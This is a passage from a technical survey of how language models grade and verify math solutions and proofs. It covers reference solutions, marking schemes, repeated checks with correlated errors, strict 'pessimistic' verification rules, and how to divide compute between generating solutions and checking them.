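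A marking scheme is a rubric written for one problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality. In one scheme, a proof earns 1 point for reducing the problem to a special case and 2 points for each of three later steps, and a proof that stops after the first of those steps can't earn more than 3.

The table gives the average distance in points between each model's score and the experts' score, so lower is better.

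| Grading model | Instructions only | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A reference solution reduced the average error for every model. The error fell by about a fifth for o3 but by only 0.1 for DeepSeek-R1, which is less than its margin of error. The marking scheme helped all six models much more. Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme helped only o3 and made the others slightly worse. Most of these graders apparently found it more useful to be given a list of the steps that matter than to work out that list from a proof.

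Part of the marking scheme's advantage comes from the set-up, because the experts scored with the same schemes. A model given the experts' scheme has their grading criteria as well as the mathematical requirements. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its agreement with the experts fell. This problem affects the results for reference solutions alone less, and those results are also the closest to the GSM8K recipe.

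Given only instructions, all six models scored too high on average. Ma's team compared o3's scores with and without the extra material and found that the unaided grader overrated the weakest proofs, those worth 0 to 2 points, by 1.7 points on average. The aided grader scored the best proofs 0.8 points higher than the unaided grader did. The team's explanation is that a grader that doesn't know how to prove the result can't tell how much of the proof an attempt has completed.

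Newer models have the same weakness with human work. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the best judge tested, Qwen 3.5 Plus, differed from the expert mark by at least two points on 26.3% of student answers, and GPT-5.2 did so on 41.1%. When judges and experts disagreed strongly, the most common error was misjudging how serious a mistake was, often by giving partial credit for reasoning the student hadn't given.

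*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results for references. GPT-5 judged 48 critically flawed proofs of two very hard olympiad problems and accepted seven. Adding a correct solution to the prompt did not eliminate these mistakes. For picking the best of several proofs, a reference or rubric did not help either, and one large model did worse with both.

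This last finding seems to conflict with the results of Ma and colleagues, who tested selection on 29 problems with 16 proofs each. Their best grader took the median of five runs of o3 with a reference and a marking scheme. It picked proofs worth 4.14 points on average, compared with 4.62 for a perfect selector. An o3 grader with no reference or scheme did clearly worse than those with a scheme. Mahdavi and colleagues used the same 29 problems, but they mainly counted how often the chosen proof was correct, and only 14 of the problems had a correct proof to choose. A reference and marking scheme might help a grader rank flawed proofs without helping it find a correct one. But with so few problems, a single changed choice moves the result by more than 3 percentage points.

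School math problems are close to the best case for grading with a reference, because the solutions are short and each step ends in a number. When a candidate solution goes wrong, its number at that step usually differs visibly from the reference's. The recipe's first requirement is therefore plausible on GSM8K, but much less so for hard proofs.

### Correct solutions that take another route

A grader that compares solutions line by line can also mark a valid step wrong because it differs from the reference. For example, a solution could subtract the 10 dollars for Netflix from Tim's 60, leaving 50, and then subtract the 16 for the bundle to get 34, without ever computing the reference's total of 26.

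On GSM8K the filters give some protection. The solution ends in 34, so the checker labels it correct, and the filters discard any rationale that rejects it for missing the 26. But a rationale that wrongly faults a step can still pass if it ends in "Yes", because neither filter checks the marks on individual steps.

Proofs rarely have a final number to check, so graders rely on instructions for handling proofs that differ from the reference. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, instructed its 48 expert graders to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even one that took a different path from the reference. A prompt for model graders in *QED-Nano* (2026) describes the reference as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that a proof that does what the reference does is enough, but other proofs may be just as good.

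Models differ in how well they grade when told to allow other methods. Ma and colleagues gave three models the reference solution and the marking scheme, and varied how strictly they had to apply the scheme. The strongest grader, o3, did best with a flexible instruction that allowed other methods, with an average error of 0.96 points compared with 1.10 for a strict one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better when they had to penalize any deviation from the scheme. Both tended to score too generously, and the strict instruction corrected for this, though it presumably also led them to mark down some unusual but valid proofs.

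A weak grader may therefore do better overall by being unfair to solutions that differ from the reference. If its gradings are used to train the verifier, the verifier could learn the same bias, and proofs have no answer key for filtering out the grading mistakes.

### Better rationales, and more of them

To test the recipe, Zhang and colleagues trained one verifier on rationales that Gemini had written with a reference solution and another on rationales it had written without one. Both verifiers were Gemma models with 7 billion parameters and chose among 16 solutions to each GSM8K test problem. Accuracy was 91.7% for the verifier trained on rationales written with a reference and 87.8% for the other, a difference of about 50 problems out of roughly 1,300.

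Verifiers of the same size that answered only "Yes" or "No" reached roughly 88% to 90% on this benchmark. Those figures come from a different experiment, so a one-point difference means little. Still, writing out the reasoning seems not to have helped a verifier trained on unguided rationales. Any advantage of written checks on GSM8K depended on training text of reasonable quality.

The result fits the idea that guided rationales are sounder, but it doesn't show this directly, because it measures the verifier and not the rationales. Zhang's team concede that the training rationales may contain errors but don't report how many. A grader with a reference also reaches the right verdict more often, so more of its rationales pass the filter. Unless the two training sets were the same size, some of the gain may come from having more data rather than sounder rationales.

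More training data improved the verifiers. As the team increased the number of rationales per solution from one to two to four, both the share of correct verdicts and the best-of-16 accuracy rose. Increasing the number of solutions per problem from 8 to 32 had a similar effect. The verifier wrote a single check at temperature zero in these tests, so the gains did not come from averaging many checks.

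They suspect that several rationales for the same solution stop the verifier from memorizing the errors in any one of them. If one rationale places the error on the wrong line and three others place it on the right one, the verifier mostly learns to pick the right line. This is plausible because at most about 230,000 solutions were available, while the full training schedule ran to 19 million examples. With one rationale per solution, the verifier could have trained on each rationale dozens of times.

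However, averaging removes only errors that vary between rationales. If Gemini misreads a certain kind of problem the same way every time, all four rationales will contain that misreading.

### Checking once the reference is gone

Removing the reference changes what the verifier can learn from a rationale. Write $q(v \mid x, y, s)$ for the probability that the grader writes rationale $v$ when it sees problem $x$, candidate $y$ and reference $s$. The verifier sees only $x$ and $y$. To make its loss as small as possible, it has to match the average over the references the grader might have had:

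$$p_\theta(v \mid x, y) \approx \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,q(v \mid x, y, s)\,\big]$$

where only rationales that passed the filters count.

In Tim's case, a good training rationale states that the bundle costs 16 dollars. The grader could copy that number from the reference, but the verifier has to work it out from the problem. If it can, training rewards it for doing so, and it learns to check a step by working out what the step should give and comparing that with what the candidate wrote. If the problem is too hard for it, the best it can do is write a plausible number instead.

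The recipe should therefore work best on problems the verifier can more or less solve, and it may teach the verifier to make things up confidently on the rest. Zhang's team did not test this directly, but it fits their finding that adding correct solutions to the training data improves the verifier, since a better solver will get the number right more often.

Many of the published checks have lines headed "Expected Answer", a heading copied from the format of the grading prompt, although the trained verifier is given no reference answer and has to write its own. It often does this well. In a problem about tennis balls retrieved over three sets, the candidate solution adds up the sets wrongly and gets 14. The verifier's "Expected Answer" lines set up the right equation and get 10.

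In other checks, the heading "Expected Answer" doesn't reliably introduce an expected answer. In the croissant check, only the word "Correct" follows it until the faulty step. In the ice-cream check, the two conflicting figures, 6 scoops and 4, both appear under this heading, so the reference the verifier wrote contradicts itself.

The check on a problem about a swimmer named Ray is more worrying, although its verdict is right. It marks all six lines of the solution correct without calculating anything, then adds that the expected answer "is also 54 minutes". From the grader, that sentence would have reported a comparison with the reference, but the verifier had no reference. Removing the reference from the input makes the inputs the same in training and use, but the target text can still refer to it.

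An experiment by Mahan and colleagues suggests a similar danger. Models trained on rationales from a writer who already knew the right choice did badly on unfamiliar material. That writer only had to justify the verdict. Zhang's grader was better placed because it had a worked solution and could use it to find the fault. But a grader that only compares final answers is in much the same position as Mahan's writer, since it can reach the verdict without finding the fault.

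### From school problems to harder ones

The recipe needs known answers for training, so the resulting verifier does without them only when it is used. The solver must also be able to solve the training problems at least sometimes, because its own successful attempts serve as the references. If it succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a problem, there is a 36% chance that 50 attempts will all fail, leaving no reference to train with. This hardly matters for GSM8K, but it rules out the recipe for research problems unless a verifier trained on easy problems can check hard ones.

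Zhang and colleagues tested this with a verifier based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and trained only on GSM8K. They applied it to 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, with 32 candidate solutions for each. Accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6%.

As on the word lists, any decent way of choosing among 32 candidates would have produced some of that rise, so the comparison with other methods is more informative. The generative verifier did better than self-consistency, and it needed only five candidates to match the discriminative verifier's result with 32. It was ahead at every difficulty level and especially strong in algebra and precalculus.

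A problem about a line shows what carries over. The candidate simplifies $-1 + \tfrac{3}{2}(x-8)$ to $\tfrac{3}{2}x - \tfrac{23}{2}$. The verifier, which had practised on shopping bills and swimming times, redoes the step and correctly gets $\tfrac{3}{2}x - 13$. The discriminative verifier gave the wrong solution a score of 0.83. The generative verifier gave it 0.44, so averaged over 32 checks it was still far from certain. In another case, a candidate splits the square root of 53 into the square roots of 49 and 4. The verifier rightly objects, but gives as its reason that the square root of 53 is a prime number. (It is 53 that is prime.)

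The team also tested the verifiers on four mathematics sets from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. The generative verifier beat the discriminative one by 0.5 percentage points in elementary mathematics, 1.3 in high-school mathematics, 3.1 in college mathematics and 3.5 in abstract algebra, where it scored 53.5%. The lead grows with difficulty, which agrees with the MATH result, but the differences are small and have no reported error margins.

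Only the last stage of training was limited to GSM8K. The underlying Gemma model had presumably been trained on much harder mathematics before that, and fine-tuning on school problems may mainly have taught it to apply what it knew to someone else's solution. The transfer is useful either way, but it should extend only as far as the underlying model's own mathematical ability. MATH is also an old benchmark that is now easy for strong models, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to problems near the limit of what current models can solve.

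### Training with a rubric and testing without one

Of the researchers discussed here, Mahdavi and colleagues came closest to testing how withholding a reference affects the grading of proofs. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open model that reasons at length before answering, to judge whether a proof is correct. The model wrote several judgements of each proof and was rewarded for those whose verdict matched the human label, which made such judgements more probable. The prompt included a rubric for the problem in some runs but not in others.

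They report F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is high only when both are high. One test set consists of proofs from recent olympiads, and few of the proofs are correct. The other is ProofBench, where a proof that scores 6 or 7 counts as correct.

| Training | Rubric at test time | F1, recent olympiads | F1, ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 37.2 | 54.8 |
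| None | Yes | 39.3 | 70.8 |
| Without a rubric | No | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| Without a rubric | Yes | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| With a rubric | Yes | 56.7 | 76.5 |
| With a rubric | No | not reported | not reported |

On the olympiad proofs, the best verifier had trained without a rubric and received one only for the test. It scored 73.4, compared with 56.7 for the verifier that had a rubric in both training and testing. On ProofBench, the first verifier scored 70.2 and the second 76.5, so training with a rubric did not consistently lower scores.

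Differences in precision and recall explain most of the reversal. The verifier that was given a rubric only at test time was stricter on both sets. On the olympiad proofs, this raised precision from 39.7% to 59.7% and lowered recall by only 4 points. On ProofBench, it raised precision from 77.2% to 86.7% but lowered recall by 17 points. The two training methods seem to have produced verifiers with different thresholds for accepting a proof, and which one performs better depends on the test set. Training with a full reference proof and testing with a rubric gave almost the same results as using the rubric throughout.

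The team also tried problems with final answers, using the right answer as the rubric. This raised precision from 60% to 92% before any training. They point out that the judge then only has to compare two answers, the same shortcut that weakens the verdict filter in the GSM8K recipe.

None of these runs tests that recipe. The relevant row of the table, where the verifier trains with a rubric and then grades without one, has no results. Even that row would match imperfectly, because Mahdavi's verifier read the rubric during training and could come to depend on it, whereas Zhang's verifier never saw a reference and only imitated text by a grader that had. The reward also depended only on verdicts, so training did not favour rationales that located the real fault. A proper test would have a grader write rationales for the same proofs with and without a rubric, train one verifier on each set,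 and compare the two verifiers with no rubric available.

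## Checking the same solution many times

Without a reference, a verifier has to work out what each step should give, and its result can vary from run to run. One rationale may redo a calculation correctly while the next repeats the candidate's mistake. With more computation, the verifier can either write several independent rationales for the same solution and have a program combine their verdicts, or write one longer rationale that leaves room to recheck its own work. A discriminative verifier can do neither, because it gives a solution the same score every time.

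### Averaging over rationales

Zhang and colleagues sample $K$ rationales and average the probability of "Yes" that follows each one:

$$r_K(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v^{(i)}, I), \qquad v^{(i)} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}})$$

The method is called majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. The two can give different results. For example, three rationales with "Yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.05 give two votes for "Yes" but an average of 0.40. Averaging is more convenient for best-of-N because it rarely produces ties.

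The MATH problem about a line shows how a single check can mislead. The printed check finds the candidate's mistake and answers "No", but the verifier's average score over 32 rationales was 0.438. If every rationale ended in a near-certain verdict, 14 accepted the solution and 18 rejected it, so a single check would have passed the wrong answer about 44% of the time. The average isn't very reliable either, because at that rate most of a new set of 32 would accept the solution nearly one time in five.

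Repeated checks were similarly split on some of the GSM8K examples. The printed verdicts on the Carol's song and tennis ball solutions are both "No", but the averages over all the checks were 0.25 and 0.33.

On GSM8K, averaging over just two sampled rationales beat a single check at temperature zero for all three sizes of trained Gemma verifier (2, 7 and 9 billion parameters), and accuracy kept rising with more votes. All three also did better than Gemini 1.0 Pro as a prompted judge with the same number of votes, so voting did not make up for Gemini not being trained as a verifier.

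### When the majority is right

Suppose that each check of a solution gives the right verdict with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority of an odd number $K$ of checks is then right with probability

$$P_K(p) = \sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{K-j}$$

Majority voting makes the verifier's usual verdict more likely to be the final one, whether or not that verdict is right. If each check is right 70% of the time, the majority of five is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 33 about 99%. But if a solution is deceptive, perhaps because it skips an easily missed word like "each", a check might be right only 40% of the time. The majority of five is then right 32% of the time, and the majority of 33 about 12%.

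Any real set of solutions contains some that the verifier usually judges correctly and some that it usually gets wrong. As an invented example, suppose a check is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the solutions and 20% of the time on the rest. A single check is then right 76% of the time overall. Taking the majority verdict of five checks raises this to 80.5%, and with very many checks it settles at 80%. The limit is the share of solutions on which the verifier is right more often than not, and in this example a few checks are enough to reach it.

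### Errors that repeat

These checks tend to be wrong on the same solutions, even though the verifier samples each rationale independently. In the invented example, a check is wrong 24% of the time. But if the first check of a solution is wrong, the second has a 57% chance of being wrong too, because the solution is probably one of the deceptive ones.

One model's checks are likely to behave this way because they all come from the same parameters, with the same gaps in knowledge, and are run on the same candidate text.

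A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, puts a number on the loss. If the errors of any two checks have correlation $\rho$, then $k$ checks are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the example $\rho$ is 0.43, so 32 checks are worth about 2.2 independent checks, and no number of them is worth more than $1/\rho$, or 2.3. The formula describes how stable the average is across solutions and doesn't translate directly into accuracy, but it explains why the gains stop so early.

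Mahdavi and colleagues found that GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 flawed olympiad proofs, and that a majority vote over five judgements did not fix the problem because the errors repeated. If each judgement had an independent 15% chance of accepting a flawed proof, the vote should have left only about one wrongly accepted proof.

They also measured where the gains stop when a model selects the best of several proofs. Accuracy rose with the number of judgements per proof until somewhere between 20 and 32, then stayed flat up to 45, the most they tried. With 32 judgements, chance typically moves the average by no more than about 0.09, and doubling the number only reduces this to 0.06. The remaining error is mostly shared across judgements.

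### A verifier trained by reinforcement learning

Zhang's verifiers learned by imitating written checks. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) instead trained a verifier by reinforcement learning, so they didn't need written checks. The model reads a problem and a solution, reasons at length, and ends with 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The reward is $+1$ if this verdict matches the solution's label and $-1$ if it doesn't. A program labeled each solution by comparing its final answer with a reference answer, so Heimdall needs reference answers for training but not for use.

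A solver wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and Shi and Jin trained the verifier only on problems with both right and wrong solutions. When all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, a verifier can earn the reward by judging how hard the problem looks, without finding any mistake. The trained verifier was less accurate when Shi and Jin included these problems.

Shi and Jin tested Heimdall on solutions to AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems with whole-number answers. Its accuracy was 62.5% before training and 94.5% after, compared with 80.9% for OpenAI's o1-mini prompted to act as a judge. Taking a majority vote over up to 64 checks per solution raised Heimdall's accuracy to about 97.5%. The corresponding figure on AIME 2025 was 96.0%, which is the better estimate because Shi and Jin had used the 2024 problems to choose which version of the model to keep.

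Voting removed more than half of the errors on the 2024 set, but it would have removed far more if the errors were independent. Five independent checks, each right 94.5% of the time, would give a wrong majority on fewer than 0.2% of solutions, whereas voting over 64 of Heimdall's checks still left 2.5% judged wrongly. Shi and Jin attribute the remaining errors to bias in the model that more sampling can't remove.

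Some of that bias seems to come from weaknesses in the underlying model. In a test where Heimdall chose among 256 solutions per problem, four problems had only one correct solution each. Heimdall found one of the four, and the three it missed all needed spatial reasoning, at which its base model was weak. However, a problem's difficulty for the solver was a poor predictor of Heimdall's errors. On one problem that the solver got right 67% of the time, Heimdall misjudged 17 of 64 solutions.

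Repeated checks also help to prevent lucky scores, because a wrong solution can easily get a perfect average from only one or two checks. Shi and Jin group the solutions by final answer and subtract a penalty from answers with little support:

$$S(a) = \bar v_a - \frac{c\,\ln(MN)}{1 + M n_a}$$

Here $N$ is the number of solutions, $M$ the number of checks on each, $n_a$ the number of solutions that reach answer $a$, and $\bar v_a$ the average verdict on them. The constant $c$ was 0.1, and the rule selects the answer with the highest $S(a)$. With 16 solutions and four checks each, an answer that appears once and passes all four checks scores about 0.92, while one that appears ten times and passes 95% of its checks scores about 0.94. When $M$ was small, this rule chose better than taking the solution with the highest average. As $M$ grew, the gap at first narrowed because the averages became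 more reliable.

Shi and Jin also used repeated checks to screen a published collection of machine-written problems and solutions. Heimdall checked 8,192 problem-solution pairs eight times each and rejected nearly half of them with high confidence. Shi and Jin looked at ten of the pairs that had failed all eight checks, and all ten rejections were justified. This is some evidence that unanimous rejections can be trusted, but ten cases are few, and they did not report a similar review of the pairs that passed.

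### One longer check

Heimdall's rationales grew longer during training as its accuracy rose, which Shi and Jin present as evidence that verification improves with longer reasoning. But accuracy improved fastest at the start, while length was still fluctuating, and its gains shrank later as length grew steadily. Since the model's parameters were changing throughout, we can't tell from these trends how much of the improvement came from writing more and how much from having learned more.

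Extra length should still help, because a long rationale can check the same result in two ways, by following the derivation forwards and by testing whether the conclusion satisfies the conditions of the problem. In one printed example, a solution derives a general formula for a sequence, and Heimdall both goes through the derivation and calculates particular terms to see whether they fit. Separate short rationales can't build on one another like this. But if a long rationale starts from a misreading of the problem, the error may persist to the end, whereas a fresh rationale has at least some chance of avoiding it.

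Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared raising the setting that controls how long GPT-5-mini reasons with running several checks in parallel. With the same number of tokens, the parallel checks judged proofs more accurately, and they also finish sooner. The comparison covers only one model, and it depends on the rule used to combine the checks, which rejected a proof if any check reported a fault.

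### Panels of different models

Repeated checks by one model may all miss the same errors, so adding checks by other models might help. Mahdavi's team tried this on 60 problems with eight proofs each, averaging the scores from different models. The combinations generally did no better than the best model in them. The exception included a small model trained on proofs from the same collection as the test, and the team think this training is why it helped.

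*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of different models overlap. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by Kish's formula their nine votes were worth 2.2 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%.

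The nine models all agreed on 319 pairs but were wrong on 9.1% of those, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Asking them to reason before answering made the results slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.46 and lowering the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli takes this to mean that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors.

People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" are a matter of opinion. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel's votes were worth only 2.7 independent votes. On RewardBench they were worth only 2.0, and the best single model scored 95.5% to the panel's 92.7%. Neither task involves checking mathematical solutions. Both results also come from a panel of models, and repeated checks by one model probably have even more in common.

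Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. They also found that the best way to combine votes depends on whether most judges share an error or only a small group does. They advise choosing the voting method on examples with trusted answers before using it on new material. For problems that nobody has solved, those examples have to come from other problems.

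### Rejecting on a single objection

Majority voting does badly with faults that are hard to notice. Suppose a check catches the fault in a flawed solution 10% of the time and raises a false alarm on a correct solution 2% of the time. A majority of 64 checks will almost certainly accept both. If the verifier instead accepts a solution only when all 64 checks pass it, the flawed solution gets through with probability $0.9^{64}$, or 0.1%, but the correct one gets through with probability $0.98^{64}$, or only 27%.

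These are the extremes, and a rule in between can do much better:

| Rule | Flawed solution accepted | Correct solution accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A single check | 90% | 98% |
| Majority of 64 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| All 64 pass it | 0.1% | 27% |
| At most two of 64 object | 4% | 86% |
| At most three of 64 object | 11% | 96% |

Averaging the checks preserves a difference between solutions that a majority verdict discards. The flawed solution would average about 0.90 and the correct one 0.98, so best-of-N would usually choose the correct one, even though nearly every check accepted both. Getting a yes-or-no answer from the average is harder, because someone has to pick a threshold.

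The table assumes that every flawed solution has the same 10% chance of detection, but checks by the same model can share errors. If the verifier catches a fifth of all faults half the time and never catches the rest, its average detection rate is still 10%, but 80% of flawed solutions pass however many checks it writes. Shared errors can also reduce the number of correct solutions that a unanimity rule rejects. If the 2% false-alarm rate comes entirely from a few correct solutions, the others pass every time. So 64 checks by one model will probably let through more than 0.1% of flawed solutions and reject fewer than 73% of correct ones.

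Huang and colleagues report that *DeepSeekMath-V2* checks each candidate proof 64 times. They studied the strict rule on its own, rejecting a proof if any check reported a fault. They call this pessimistic verification, a name that Shi and Jin also use for their selection formula. On 300 graded olympiad proofs, running more checks steadily improved the results under this rule but hardly changed them under majority voting. The team argues that a model rarely finds a fault and seldom reports one without a sound reason, so a single objection deserves more weight than many approvals.

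The best version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops once a check reports a fault. On a set of 1,000 proofs, with at most seven checks per proof, it raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%. Some of the improvement in catching flawed proofs may come from looking at smaller pieces rather than from the additional checks.

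*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the same rule and notes that another run can add objections but cannot remove any. More runs can therefore only make the verifier stricter, and the right number depends on whether false acceptances or false rejections do more harm.

Mahdavi's team tried a less strict remedy. They noticed that when the model judged a flawed proof several times, it often found the mistake at least once, but the majority vote still accepted the proof. So they had the model read its own judgements and choose the best one. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, this raised precision on recent olympiad proofs from 46% to 54% but lowered recall from 99% to 91%. The method made no difference when the task was to pick the best of several proofs.

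How often the strict rule wrongly rejects a proof depends on the verifier. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the proofs that graders had marked correct but their method had rejected. With GPT-5 as the verifier, nine of the 20 rejections were based on a serious error that the graders had missed, nine on a minor one, and two on objections that made no sense. With the much smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 made no sense. A single objection from a strong verifier is often worth acting on, but a weak verifier will eventually object to almost any proof if it checks it enough times.

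## Dividing compute between solving and checking

Every check uses computation that could have gone toward another solution. Zhang's team compared their verifier with self-consistency voting at equal numbers of solutions, which doesn't count the computation used for checking. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison at equal computation and found that voting did better at most practical compute budgets.

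They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, as a verifier in much the same way as Zhang, using checks written by GPT-4o. On competition problems from MATH, the verifier needed only a quarter as many solutions as voting to match its accuracy, but it wrote 32 checks of each solution.

### What a check costs

A language model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ arithmetic operations for every token it writes. If a solution takes $T_S$ tokens and a check takes $T_V$, then $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each cost

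$$2P\,(T_S S + T_V S V) = 2P\,T_S \cdot S(1+\lambda V), \qquad \lambda = \frac{T_V}{T_S}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution, not the weight in Zhang's loss. One solution takes $2PT_S$ compute, and the total is $S(1+\lambda V)$ times that. Voting needs no checks, so its total is $S$ times the compute for one solution.

Singhi's team let the solver write up to 1,024 tokens and the trained verifier up to 2,048, so they set $\lambda = 2$. With 32 checks, each solution takes as much compute as 65 unchecked ones, and 32 checked solutions take as much as 2,080 unchecked ones. Generating a quarter as many solutions but checking each one 32 times therefore takes about 16 times as much compute, rather than saving any.

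The formula is only approximate because its $\lambda$ is based on length limits rather than measured lengths, and it omits the tokens a verifier reads. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, measured the tokens written and read by a much more compute-intensive system, which rewrites a solution as a chain of justified steps and has several model calls judge them. On 100 GPQA questions, the system wrote as many tokens per problem as 8.5 ordinary solutions, or 19 when tokens read are also counted. Neither figure measures waiting time, which depends on the hardware and on how many checks run in parallel.

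### What the extra computation bought

Singhi and colleagues varied the numbers of solutions and checks for several models, always using the same underlying model to solve and check. In the table, "trained" means the model was trained to verify, and "prompted" means it was only instructed to verify.

| Model and verifier | Problems | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
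|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | AIME 2024 | 16× | score nearly doubles | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA Diamond | not reported | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

QwQ-32B is a model that reasons at length before answering, so the pattern isn't limited to models that write short solutions.

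On MATH, voting with Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving at about 128 solutions. Beyond that point, more computation could produce more correct answers only with the verifier, so the large multiples in the last column don't mean that voting would have used the same computation better. The largest mixture that Singhi's team compared with voting, 256 solutions with 32 checks each, takes as much computation as generating 16,640 solutions, or 130 times 128. The 3.8% gain therefore seems to come from the largest amounts of computation tested.

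The gains are uncertain, partly because the test sets are small. Singhi's team used 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions, and an AIME set has 30 problems. A gain of 2.5% is less than two questions on GPQA and less than one problem on AIME, though it is unclear from the paper whether these figures are percentage points or relative gains. The doubling on AIME 2024 also starts from a low base. In a separate experiment, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (*What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B solved one of the 30 problems in a single attempt.

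### Splitting a larger budget

Someone who does use a verifier has to decide how many solutions to write and how many times to check each one. Singhi's team looked for a rule by fixing the number of solutions, raising the number of checks, and plotting the success rate against the cost. This gave one curve for each number of solutions, and at any given cost the highest curve identifies the best number. They smoothed the curves, read off the best number at many costs, and fitted a power law to the results. Then they repeated the procedure with the number of checks fixed instead. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, with up to 128 solutions and 128 checks of each, the fits were

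$$S_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.39}$$

where $C$ is the budget. A tenfold budget multiplies the best number of solutions by $10^{0.57}$, or 3.7, and the best number of checks per solution by $10^{0.39}$, or 2.5. If the best split of some budget were 16 solutions with 8 checks each, ten times that budget would call for about 59 solutions with 20 checks each.

With many checks per solution, the cost is roughly proportional to $S \times V$, so the two exponents should add up to about one, and here they add up to 0.96. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. The latter pair would multiply the total number of checks by 13 for every tenfold increase in budget, which can't continue for long. The exact exponents are rough, but in all three fits the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks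 per solution.

A formula from Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, helps explain why neither number should grow alone. Suppose a solver is right with probability $p$ on each attempt, and a verifier accepts correct solutions with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. If the system submits a random accepted solution, its chance of success with $N$ solutions is

$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

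where $s$ is the chance that the verifier accepts a given solution. The second factor is the chance that it accepts at least one of the $N$, which more solutions soon push close to 1. The fraction in front is the verifier's precision, and more solutions don't change it.

If each solution is correct with probability $p = 0.25$, and the verifier accepts correct solutions with probability $\tau = 0.9$ and incorrect ones with probability $f = 0.2$, then 60% of accepted solutions are correct. Sampling eight solutions and returning one that the verifier accepts gives a correct answer 58.6% of the time, so sampling more can add at most 1.4 percentage points. If better checking reduced $f$ to 0.1, precision would rise to 75%, and eight solutions would give a correct answer 70.7% of the time.

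Extra checks don't always reduce wrong acceptances, though. Iyengar used a public collection of solutions by Llama-3.1-70B that eight models had judged. On GPQA, using a majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call reduced wrong acceptances by a quarter. Success rose by 1.2 points with four solutions per question and by 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, nine calls raised wrong acceptances from 50.7% to 53.4%, and success hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers there had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

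Iyengar also turned the exponents 0.57 and 0.39 into a fixed rule for other settings. The rule came within 0.05 points of the best possible split on MATH-500 but fell 1.2 points short on GPQA. It fell almost 12 points short in a test on MATH that included choosing between solvers of different sizes, mainly because it selected a solver too large for small budgets. Iyengar acknowledges that this result is weak evidence about Singhi's original claim, which concerned a single solver. A planner that first measured the solver's and verifier's error rates on a sample of problems was more consistent, and its best version stayed within about 0.8 points of the best split in every setting. However, measuring those rates requires problems with known answers.

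### Where checking is worth the cost

Singhi's team found that harder problems benefited more from verification. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, the trained verifier with 32 checks solved up to 30% more problems than voting did. The gain was smaller on the easiest level partly because a method that already solves 95% of easy problems can't improve by more than about 5%.

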